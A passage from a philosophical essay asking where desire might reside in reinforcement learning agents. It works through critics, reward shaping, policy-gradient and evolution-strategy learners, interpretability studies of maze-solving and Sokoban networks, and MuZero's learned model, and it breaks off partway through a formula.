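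One of her examples is binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different image in each eye see the two images alternate. They tend to see an image associated with reward first, or for longer, and an image associated with punishment less. Another is remembering to do something later. People do this better when they are paid for it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, do it worse.

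Haas claims only that valuation is widespread in the mind, and says that enough cases of selection without valuation would refute this. She rejects the stronger claim that valuation guides all selection because it is too easy to falsify, and the stronger claim that valuation comes before all other thinking because it is impossible to falsify.

Haas's examples are good evidence that reward influences far more than deliberate choice, but weaker evidence for the critic in particular, because valuation covers both reward and expected reward. The Parkinson's findings are hard to use as evidence for the critic because the disease destroys dopamine neurons, which on the standard account carry the prediction error rather than the stored values. *The Evaluative Mind* leaves the relation between valuation and desire for later work, although her valuational theory of desire gives one answer.

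The idea of a common currency also has opponents. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* reports their objections that several routes to action bypass value and that very different psychological systems don't share a currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that there is no universal scale, and that people can compare options only with respect to something more specific, such as a present goal. These objections concern people, whereas a program with a single critic has a common currency because its designer gave it one. But if the objections are right, human desires are organised differently from a critic's estimates, and the analogy between them is weaker than it looks.

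### Would a critic want heroin?

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the dopamine system, proposes that human preferences may be largely the output of a critic. What people call their values would then be almost the same as value in reinforcement learning, an estimate of discounted future reward, but computed from much richer representations. On this view, someone who says she values freedom has a concept of freedom that triggers dopamine release. The proposal also covers small subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program.

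Herd's interest is partly practical. If a single critic governed an AI system's behaviour, people might be able to adjust its goals by editing the critic. His evidence includes a study in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of learning how much water was coming, even though knowing did not change the amount. He acknowledges that most of the good evidence comes from animals doing simple tasks, so extending it to freedom is conjecture.

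A system that could reward itself by thinking about freedom might do nothing else. Herd replies that the critic learns to distinguish imagining something from planning to bring it about, and that imagined rewards are weaker than real ones. Someone who daydreams about meat all afternoon is still hungry in the evening, so the critic lowers its estimate of the daydream's value.

One opponent of the proposal gives the example of heroin. Heroin would greatly excite the reward system of almost anyone who took it, but most people who have never tried it do not want it. The opponent argues that this preference is stored in the actor as a result of the person's history, so anyone who studied only the reward circuitry would get the person's preferences wrong. Herd answers that the critic also evaluates the outcomes people imagine before they act. Someone who thinks about withdrawal and degradation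 gives those outcomes a very low value.

The objection seems to me to run together how the reward system would respond to heroin and what the critic currently estimates.

A critic that has never encountered heroin has had no experience that would raise its estimate of heroin's value, just as Marge expected little from frog legs before she tried them. So the example counts against inferring people's desires from what would reward them, but much less against inferring them from what people have learned to expect.

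A former addict who is determined to stay off heroin is a harder case, because her critic has learned a very high estimate for the drug. If a preference is what a person chooses on balance, the critic's estimate is not her preference. But a person can have a desire that other desires outweigh, and most people would say she still craves heroin. Herd's proposal is therefore more plausible as an account of desire than of preference.

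### Means and ends in the critic

In the cheese world, the critic does not mark the doorway as a means to the cheese. It assigns a value of 0.9 to the start, 1 to the doorway and 0 to the cheese, because reaching the cheese ends the episode. If these values measured the agent's desires, the agent would want the doorway most, the start almost as much, and the cheese not at all.

Action values are better, since stepping onto the cheese has a value of 1 and going to the doorway has a value of 0.9. But the difference comes only from the discount. An action that immediately gave a reward of 0.9 and ended the episode would have the same value as going to the doorway, although that action would get the agent something for its own sake and going to the doorway only moves it closer to the cheese.

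Haas's theory of desire allows for a critic that doesn't distinguish wanting coffee from wanting to grind the beans, because it counts both as desires. De Font-Reaulx would go further and deny that there is a distinction. Anyone who thinks the two differ needs something besides the critic to explain how. The reward function is the obvious place to look, since it gives 1 for the cheese and 0 for the doorway.

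### Different values, same behaviour

The critic's numbers can also change drastically while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Designers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, so that an agent learns faster. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one type of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for the end of an episode. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

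$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, nearly all of these extras cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the state where the agent started, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

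Suppose the doorway has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0. Entering the doorway adds 0.9 to the reward, and moving on from it subtracts 1, whether the agent takes the cheese or leaves.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: go to the doorway | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start: leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
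| Doorway: step onto the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doorway: leave | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The doorway's state value drops from 1 to 0, while the start's stays at 0.9. The best actions do not change, and neither do the gaps in value between the actions in each square. Even an agent that chose actions at random, with probabilities set by those gaps, would behave exactly as before.

If state values were desires, the agent would have gone from wanting the doorway more than anything to not wanting it at all. People whose desires differ this much can still behave the same way. Two commuters may take the same train every day, one because she loves trains and the other because he has to get to work. The commuters would act differently if a neighbour offered them a lift, but no comparable test would distinguish the two cheese agents. For example, if we add a new square, with a potential of 0, from which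 the agent can step to either the start or the doorway, the original agent values these moves at 0.81 and 0.9. The shaped agent gets no bonus for moving to the start and expects $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. It gets a bonus of 0.9 for moving to the doorway and expects nothing more, so it gives the two moves the same values as the original agent.

The two agents also learn in the same way. Each of the shaped critic's estimates is the original estimate minus the potential, so the potentials cancel in the TD error:

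$$\big(R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + \gamma\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(V(s) - \Phi(s)\big) = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If someone removes the cheese, both agents get an error of −1 when they step forward, and both learn to stop. A theory that identifies desires with state values implies that these agents want very different things, although nothing they do, learn or would do differs. This is a good reason to reject the theory, at least for anyone who thinks that desires must make some difference.

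A defender could instead identify desires with the differences between action values, which shaping doesn't change. The agent at the doorway would then prefer the cheese to leaving by 1 under either reward scheme. But a policy can encode the same preferences without estimating returns, so this version gives up much of what made the critic a distinctive candidate. The defender could also say that a critic's estimate has meaning only together with the reward it predicts. The shaped critic's 0 for the doorway would then correctly predict shaped reward, and the desire would belong to the critic and reward function jointly.

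The reward theory also has some trouble here. If desire depends on received reward, as Schroeder and Arpaly hold, the shaped agent seems to want the doorway for its own sake, because entering it brings a reward of 0.9. If desire depends on the whole learning signal, the two agents want the same things, but the signal no longer separates ends from means.

### Mistaking value for reward

Potential-based shaping is harmless because the agent loses the bonus when it leaves the state that earned it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a plain reward for reaching a useful state is much riskier. In the paper's motivating example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of her AI assistant. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice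 cream rather than cook more vegetables.

They define the error precisely. Let $r$ be the true reward function, $V_*$ the value function of the best policy, and $\hat r$ the reward function that the agent receives in place of $r$. Then $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale ($c > 0$) and a constant shift ($k$), it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

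The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. An agent with $\beta = 1$ is rewarded for value alone.

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to move on from it succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which gives −1. From there it can stay or go on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

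With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The instrumental goal's value is about 18.6 above that of the common state, and the terminal goal's is about 19.8 above it. The two goals therefore have almost equal value, although their rewards are −1 and 20. Now suppose that a designer instead rewards the agent with 1 for every step at the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the terminal goal's reward. Under this reward, cycling would earn about 0.21 per step and staying would earn 1, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, where its true reward is −1 on every step.

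Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the degree of conflation. For any fixed minimum $\beta$, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is best under $\hat r$ has a true average reward of −1. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of about 0.06 is enough.

They also show how a common way of learning rewards could cause the mistake. Suppose people compare pairs of steps that begin in the same state, and choose partly by what they expect to happen afterwards. If the learning method assumes that they choose by immediate reward alone, then with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function is their value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this learned reward function again leads to the worst possible policy. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of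 reward and value.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding states with good prospects are easy to revisit, but leave a general proof for later. They concede real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

The result matters for desire because the same numbers are harmless in a critic but do serious harm in a reward function. An agent that uses $V_*$ as a forecast leaves the instrumental goal because the terminal goal has a higher value, whereas an agent that receives $V_*$ as its reward stays because it collects 18.6 on every step. Wanting something as a means involves being ready to move on once one has it, and that readiness comes from how the rest of the agent uses the critic's number, not from the number itself. An observer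 who treats a high value estimate as a sign that the agent wants something for its own sake makes the same mistake the assistant made about Alice.

### Training the agent and making its choices

Whether the critic could realize the agent's desires depends on what it does when the agent acts. A Q-learning agent cannot choose an action without consulting its action values. In the actor-critic algorithm, the critic only trains the actor. If someone changed the trained critic's estimate for the doorway from 1 to −1, the agent's next choice at the start would be the same. On reaching the doorway, the agent would get an error of $0.9 \times (-1) - 0.9 = -1.8$, which would weaken its tendency to go there. The changed estimate would affect the actor's behaviour only through such learning.

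Designers often discard a critic of the second type after training, since it has no further use. If the critic realized the agent's desires, discarding it would remove them all without changing the agent's behaviour. An agent that kept its critic and one that lost it would both always walk to the cheese, but only the first would want anything.

One could accept this result and say that the actor without its critic acts purely out of habit, as a person can drive to work without wanting to make each particular turn. The Radioman example shows that people are willing to separate a disposition to act from a desire. But the habitual driver wants to get to work, and the stripped-down agent would have no comparable desire.

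Haas notes that past assignments of reward and value can guide selection even when no valuation is happening at that moment. This explains how the critic's estimates could still matter after the critic is gone, through the actor they trained. But it doesn't show that the agent still has those estimates, since a teacher's opinions may shape a student's writing for life without being the student's own.

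Whether the critic realizes a desire may depend on how the agent uses it. A critic that helps choose actions is plausibly at least part of a desire, whereas one that is used only to train the policy is more like a tutor. Some designs fall in between, such as game-playing programs that look a few moves ahead and use a critic to judge the positions they reach.

### How the agent divides up the world

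A critic can assign values only to the states the agent distinguishes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that these distinctions, which make up the state space, are part of what people value. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in an observant Jewish household. Masha no longer thinks that the separation of meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. This can lead to a different meal than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

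Alternatively, a state space might merely reflect an agent's values. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. A designer who wants an agent to escape from hedge mazes quickly can start with a reward for doing so, then work out which simplified map of the maze would serve that purpose best. An agent built to trim the hedges would need a map that included their height.

People's state spaces also have other sources, such as language. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which French tends to describe with a new verb. Masha's case is hypothetical, and Aronowitz says she knows of no experiments on whether people's past values persist in how they divide up their options. She relies on evidence that memories are slow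 to update. Since revising old distinctions takes effort, she thinks it may even be reasonable for people to keep them.

If Aronowitz is right, a person whose state space and rewards conflict can resolve the conflict in two ways. For example, Hamza cares about birds but sorts windows by whether they are single-pane or double-pane, though the coating matters much more for birds. On a theory that locates values only in reward, he should sort windows differently. On her theory, he could instead come to care less about birds. This seems wrong if Hamza simply overlooked the coating and would be grateful for a reminder. It is more plausible if he keeps ignoring what matters to birds after many reminders, since people take persistent inattention as a sign of not caring.

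*Goals and the Structure of Experience* presents a related theory in which state representations separate what is relevant to an agent's goals from what is not. Goals and states would then depend on each other, so neither could be fixed first.

The designer chose the squares in the cheese agent's state space, so that space at most reflects what the designer wanted. But it still determines what the critic's estimates can be about. Suppose the doorway leads to cheddar, worth 1, half the time and to brie, worth 0, the other half, and the agent could smell the difference. If its states don't include the smell, the critic gives the doorway a single value of 0.5, and the agent cannot want the cheddar doorway more than the brie doorway. If they do include it, the same learning algorithm gives the cheddar doorway a value of 1 and the brie doorway a value of 0. Pober's complaint was that the critic's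 number doesn't record what it is for. The state representation supplies part of that record, so anyone who locates desire in the critic has to include the states along with the numbers.

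## The policy in agents that have no critic

Some agents never have a critic. They learn a policy directly from the returns of whole episodes, without estimating the value of any state or computing a temporal-difference error. If such an agent had a desire, the policy would be the only learned part where it could be found.

### Learning from whole returns

The standard example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent follows its policy to the end of an episode. The training program then works out the return $G_t$ that followed each action and adjusts the policy's weights, $\theta$:

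$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $A_t$ more likely in state $S_t$. The return determines how far they move.

In the cheese world, the weights are preferences like those of the actor in the actor-critic agent. They all start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Suppose the agent happens to go to the doorway and then step onto the cheese, for a return of 0.9 from the start. The preference for going to the doorway rises by $0.5 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.225$, and the preference for leaving falls by the same amount. The probability of going to the doorway rises from 0.5 to

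$$\frac{e^{0.225}}{e^{0.225} + e^{-0.225}} \approx 0.61$$

The return from the doorway is 1, so the probability of stepping onto the cheese rises to about 0.62. REINFORCE credits both moves after the first episode. The actor-critic agent learned nothing about the start square in its first episode because its critic had not yet assigned any value to the doorway.

Plain REINFORCE can't learn from a missing reward, however. If someone takes the cheese away after training, every return is 0 and every update is 0, so the agent keeps walking to the empty square. Designers usually avoid this by subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the average of recent returns. With a baseline of 0.9, an episode without cheese counts as −0.9 at the start square, and the agent becomes less likely to go to the doorway. The baseline is a stored expectation of reward, so an agent that has one has the beginnings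 of a critic. (Some methods for training language models instead take the baseline from a group of answers to the same question.)

Reward affects a REINFORCE agent only by multiplying its policy updates. The policy never receives the reward as an input, and the agent doesn't store whether a preference came from one large return or several small ones. Halving every reward and doubling the learning rate would produce the same agent.

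### Varying the agent instead of its actions

A REINFORCE agent learns by trying different actions, whereas evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, try slightly different agents. One round of a simple version goes as follows.

1. Make $N$ copies of the policy and add random noise $\epsilon_i$, multiplied by a scale $\sigma$, to the weights of each copy.
2. Let each copy run whole episodes with its weights fixed, and record its score, $R_i$.
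3. Convert the scores to $Z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which each is above or below the average.
4. Move the original weights by the average of the noise, weighted by these converted scores, and discard the copies:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i \, \epsilon_i$$

Suppose a cheese agent has two weights. One sets how strongly it favours the doorway over leaving, and the other sets how strongly it favours the cheese over leaving. Both start at 0, so in each square the agent is equally likely to take either option. The noise scale is 1, and for simplicity the noise on each weight is either +1 or −1.

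| Copy | Noise on the doorway weight | Noise on the cheese weight | Average return | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0.18 | −0.31 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0.18 | −0.31 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.07 | −1.03 |

The weighted average of the noise is $(1.65 - 0.31 + 0.31 + 1.03)/4 = 0.67$ for the doorway weight and the same for the cheese weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights rise to about 0.34. The updated agent takes the right action in each square with probability 0.58, and its average return rises from 0.225 to about 0.31.

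Ingo Rechenberg described the earliest version in 1965. It compared a parent with a single offspring and kept the better one. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues applied the weighted average to deep networks that played Atari games. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, but the method needed about 10,000 copies per round and more experience overall.

Researchers long assumed that evolution strategies could not work on language models, which have billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported that they could, with only 30 copies per round. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, by 17.9 with PPO, a reinforcement learning method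 that uses a critic, and by about 21 with GRPO, which does not. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used a single group of settings for evolution strategies.

Countdown is one narrow task, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues did not thoroughly examine whether continued training damages a model's other abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) accepts that large weight changes can accompany such damage, but finds that nobody has shown they cause it. The method also takes a lot of computing time, which *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites as a reason to look for variants that need less.

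### How far the method resembles natural selection

A copy of the policy in an evolution strategy receives no learning signal. It runs its episodes with fixed weights, and only afterwards does the training program combine its score with the others. Similarly, a moth's colouring affects how many offspring the moth leaves but teaches it nothing. The policy that results from a round has not yet acted, because the program built it from the scores of other policies.

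The score can depend on more than one run of experience. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models on a direct question and a separate question about that question. The model processes the two as independent inputs. Ordinary gradient methods cannot learn across them, but an evolution strategy can because it needs only a total score for each copy of the model.

The comparison with natural selection has a limit. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 mutated copies began to score worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Natural selection could not produce this improvement, because it would have no better mutant to select.

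Suppose that random noise lowers every copy's score by about 3 points by disturbing weights that were already good. Copies whose noise points partly in a useful direction lose 2.9 points, and those whose noise points partly the opposite way lose 3.1. Every copy is worse than the parent, but the differences between them still show which way to move. Averaging preserves the useful part of the noise and shrinks the random part by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, or 5.5 for 30 copies. As a check, Dailey and colleagues instead moved the parent a small step towards the single best copy, and the model still improved, but by less than with the average.

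An evolution strategy is therefore more like an engineer who learns from damaged prototypes than a breeder who keeps the best animals. But like natural selection, it teaches an individual nothing during its life, and this is the similarity that matters for desire.

The reward theory requires a learning signal but not a critic, so the robot with a built-in cheese detector could have desires on that theory even if it learned by REINFORCE. If an evolution strategy trained the same robot, the detector could supply the score, but the robot's dispositions would stay the same however much cheese it found. It would have no desires on the reward theory unless its network contained a learning process of its own, as animals' brains do.

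### Dispositions and habits

The absence of learning is less of a problem for the action-based theory of desire. A policy is a set of dispositions to act, which seems to be exactly what the theory requires.

But the theory is about being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring something about, and the cheese agent's policy only specifies what to do in two squares. If someone blocked the doorway and opened a window beside it, an agent disposed to get the cheese would try the window. The cheese agent has no preferences about windows and no beliefs about where they lead, so it is more accurate to call it disposed to go forward than disposed to get cheese.

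A reward theorist would say that an agent with no critic has only habits. Someone whose kitchen bin has moved may keep opening the old cupboard for weeks with a used tea bag in hand. The disposition is real, but the person doesn't want tea bags in the cupboard. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a similar comparison by Sutton and Barto, who liken agents that learn without a model to habitual behaviour in psychology, and agents that use a model to goal-directed behaviour.

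Psychologists test for habit by making a reward unpleasant, away from the place where an animal works for it. If a rat trained to press a lever for food keeps pressing after the food has come to disgust it, the pressing is a habit. The REINFORCE agent would fail this test, because if the cheese became poisonous, with a reward of −1, the agent would have to eat it before its policy changed. A Q-learning agent would fail too, so the test counts against model-free learning in general, with or without a critic.

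The action theorist could answer that a large enough policy would have a suitable response to everything, and would then behave just like a creature with beliefs and desires. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) reports a discussion in which the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav objects that such a policy would need a ready-made response for every combination of goal and environment. That might be enough in simple settings such as Atari games, but he thinks even brushing one's teeth involves too many competing goals and interruptions. His objection applies to a policy that only stores responses, but a network might instead learn to work out its responses from its situation.

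### What a trained output is for

Another way to distinguish a policy from a mere set of responses is by how it came about. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets has an internal state that correlates with them, and learning has connected this state to pecking because of that correlation. On Dretske's theory, this makes the pecking an action.

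Butlin objects that the theory also covers AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Training connects some internal pattern that correlates with pandas to the output "panda", for the same sort of reason, yet AlexNet does not seem to be an agent. It is trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input, and its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

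In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a number instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect its later inputs. Going to the doorway brings no reward, but it makes the cheese available, and the agent learns to go there for that reason. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of what it does depends on the inputs it receives, and a process that involves learning has made this so.
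2. This process is influenced by how outputs affect later inputs, and it functions to promote a particular form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

An agent does not need a critic to qualify. Butlin discusses Monte Carlo control, which records the total reward that followed each action and favours the actions with the highest averages. The agent never represents which state an action leads to, but the consequences of its actions still affect what it learns. The same is true of REINFORCE. But an agent that always started at the doorway and made a single choice there would not qualify, because its choice would not affect any later input.

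Evolution strategies are harder to classify. Butlin describes reinforcement learners as storing information about how inputs relate to later feedback, but an evolution strategy keeps only one score for each copy. That score does depend on how the copy's outputs changed its later inputs. An evolved cheese agent might therefore meet the second condition but fail the first, if selection rather than learning shaped it. Butlin allows at several points that selection, like learning, can give rise to goals, which is a reason to read the first condition generously.

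Butlin defines agency by a system's history, so a policy remains an agent after its designer freezes it. A second program that learned to copy the frozen policy by supervised learning would not be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. Anyone who thinks that what a system wants depends on how it works now will find this hard to accept. Butlin holds that his account is right to distinguish the two programs because their outputs have different explanations.

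Butlin's argument doesn't answer the reward theorist's point about habit. He says his account of goals doesn't describe what distinguishes goal-directed from habitual action in animals, so a creature that acts only from habit could have goals in his sense. He also attributes goals to whole systems and only functions to their parts, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. If that is right, the cheese agent's goal isn't in its policy or any other component. It also isn't obvious that the goal is cheese, since the outputs' contribution to reward explains why the agent produces them.

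In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that only those that use a model of the environment to search forward can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. An agent that goes to the doorway because it predicts that the cheese lies beyond would be an example. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a related ability, modelling what would follow from different actions, as essential to agency itself. The cheese agent's list of preferences meets neither standard. A large policy network could meet them if it had learned an internal model of its world, which can be checked by examining the network.

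### A cheese detector in a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of +10 for reaching it. Its training used PPO, and therefore a critic, but the experiments concern the layers that produce its actions.

During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. They could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three measures of distance. The network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, so anyone who inferred its aims from its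 reward function would miss its tendency to go to the corner.

About halfway through the network, they looked at 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.

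They could also steer the network by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer. Setting a number in one channel to +5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, even if the cheese was elsewhere. Moving the cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they did not find.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but their results fit a cheese detector better. A false reading of +5.5 sent the network to a place without cheese, much as holding ice against a thermostat's sensor turns on the heating without changing the set temperature. If the channels were the network's desire for cheese, one would expect changing them to make it want cheese more or less, or want something else.

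Another of their experiments came closer to testing this. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. Adding it had no effect, though it should have strengthened a desire. These results also suggest a detector, since detecting the cheese twice gives no further reason to go there.

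The network's disposition to go towards whatever the detector marked was in the later weights, which turned the marked location into a choice of direction. An action theorist could say that the channels play the role of the belief about where the cheese is, and the later weights play the role of the desire.

Edits of this type can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common editing methods push a network into internal states it would not reach by itself. This is sometimes harmless, but it can produce behaviour that reveals little about how the network normally works. The experimenters chose the +5.5 by trial and error, so it is weaker evidence than the 40% result, which used numbers the network had produced in real mazes.

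### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play without a built-in model of the game. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

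They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's plans from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they read from it became more accurate.

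To test whether the plans mattered, they designed levels with a short solution and a longer one, then edited the network's activity to represent the longer route. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they also made edits using random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
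|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan directly from its channels. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high number at a square means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To allow for the difference in number, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which cut the share by 41.3%.

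They also found how the network builds its plans. Some weights start a path next to each box and each target, and others extend these paths one square at a time. When a path reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path-extending weights encode part of a model of the game, because they reflect how each move changes a position. By Butlin's standard for acting for reasons, this network is a much better candidate than the cheese agent, although its designers gave it no model.

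The plans resemble intentions more than desires, because editing them changed how the agent pursued its goal but not the goal itself. In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, a successful edit made the agent take a longer route, but it still pushed every box onto a target.

Some other networks have concepts built in. *Prism* (2026) describes game-playing agents that must assign each position to one of a fixed set of learned concepts before choosing a move. Overriding the concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Removing a concept used in 15.4% of positions cut the agent's win rate by 48.2 percentage points, while removing the most common one, used in 33.0%, cut it by 9.4. But a concept can have effects this large without being a desire. It may just describe the position, as a chess player's recognition of a pin does.

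In the Sokoban network, the best candidate for a desire is the group of weights that start a path at each target. They make the network treat a target as a place where a box should end up. If someone changed them to start paths at empty corners instead, the network might still detect targets just as well but push boxes into corners. That edit would change what the network pursues without changing its representation of the board, which none of the edits to the cheese channels did.

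An action theorist could reasonably call these weights a desire to get boxes onto targets, since they combine with the network's representation of the board to produce the moves that do this. A reward theorist would reply that the weights don't drive learning. During training, the reward for getting a box onto a target came from the game. After training, the network can play thousands of levels without the results changing these weights.

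## Reward predictors and world-model features in agents that plan or imagine

When the Sokoban network pushed a box onto a target during training, the game supplied the reward, and the network had no component for estimating it. An agent that compares imagined futures needs such a component, because the environment only gives rewards for steps the agent actually takes. Designers therefore give these agents a reward predictor, which estimates the reward for an imagined step. The predictor is inside the agent, so it bears on the argument that a standard agent desires nothing because something outside it computes the reward.

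A reward predictor also holds information that a critic does not. In the cheese world, a trained predictor outputs 1 for stepping onto the cheese and 0 for entering the doorway, while the critic gives the doorway a value of 1. An agent with both components therefore has an internal difference between ends and means. (If the designer pays a shaping bonus for entering the doorway, the predictor will learn to predict the bonus as well.)

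### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a program that plays games without knowing their rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero looks ahead with three functions that it learns:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

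The representation function, $h$, turns the program's observations so far, such as screen images, into a hidden state, an array of numbers. The dynamics function, $g$, takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward, $\hat r$, and the next hidden state. The prediction function, $f$, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

Before each move, MuZero runs many simulations. Each one goes as follows.

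1. Starting from the present hidden state, the search follows actions that have done well in earlier simulations, or that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches an action it has not yet tried, it applies $g$ to get a predicted reward and a new hidden state, and $f$ to get a policy and a value for that state.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards along the route of $l$ steps, with the value of the last state standing in for everything afterwards:

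$$G = \hat r^1 + \gamma \hat r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} \hat r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

4. It uses the result to update the average return of each action along the route.

In the cheese world, a simulation that goes through the doorway to the cheese gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0 = 0.9$, and one that leaves at once gives 0. The search therefore visits the doorway more often. MuZero chooses its real action according to these visit counts, after 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

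Predicted rewards have a smaller part in MuZero's learning. The program stores its games and later trains all three functions together, running them five steps forward along the actions it really took. It trains the predicted reward to match the reward it received, and the policy to match the search's visit counts. In Atari games, the target for the value is

$$z_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

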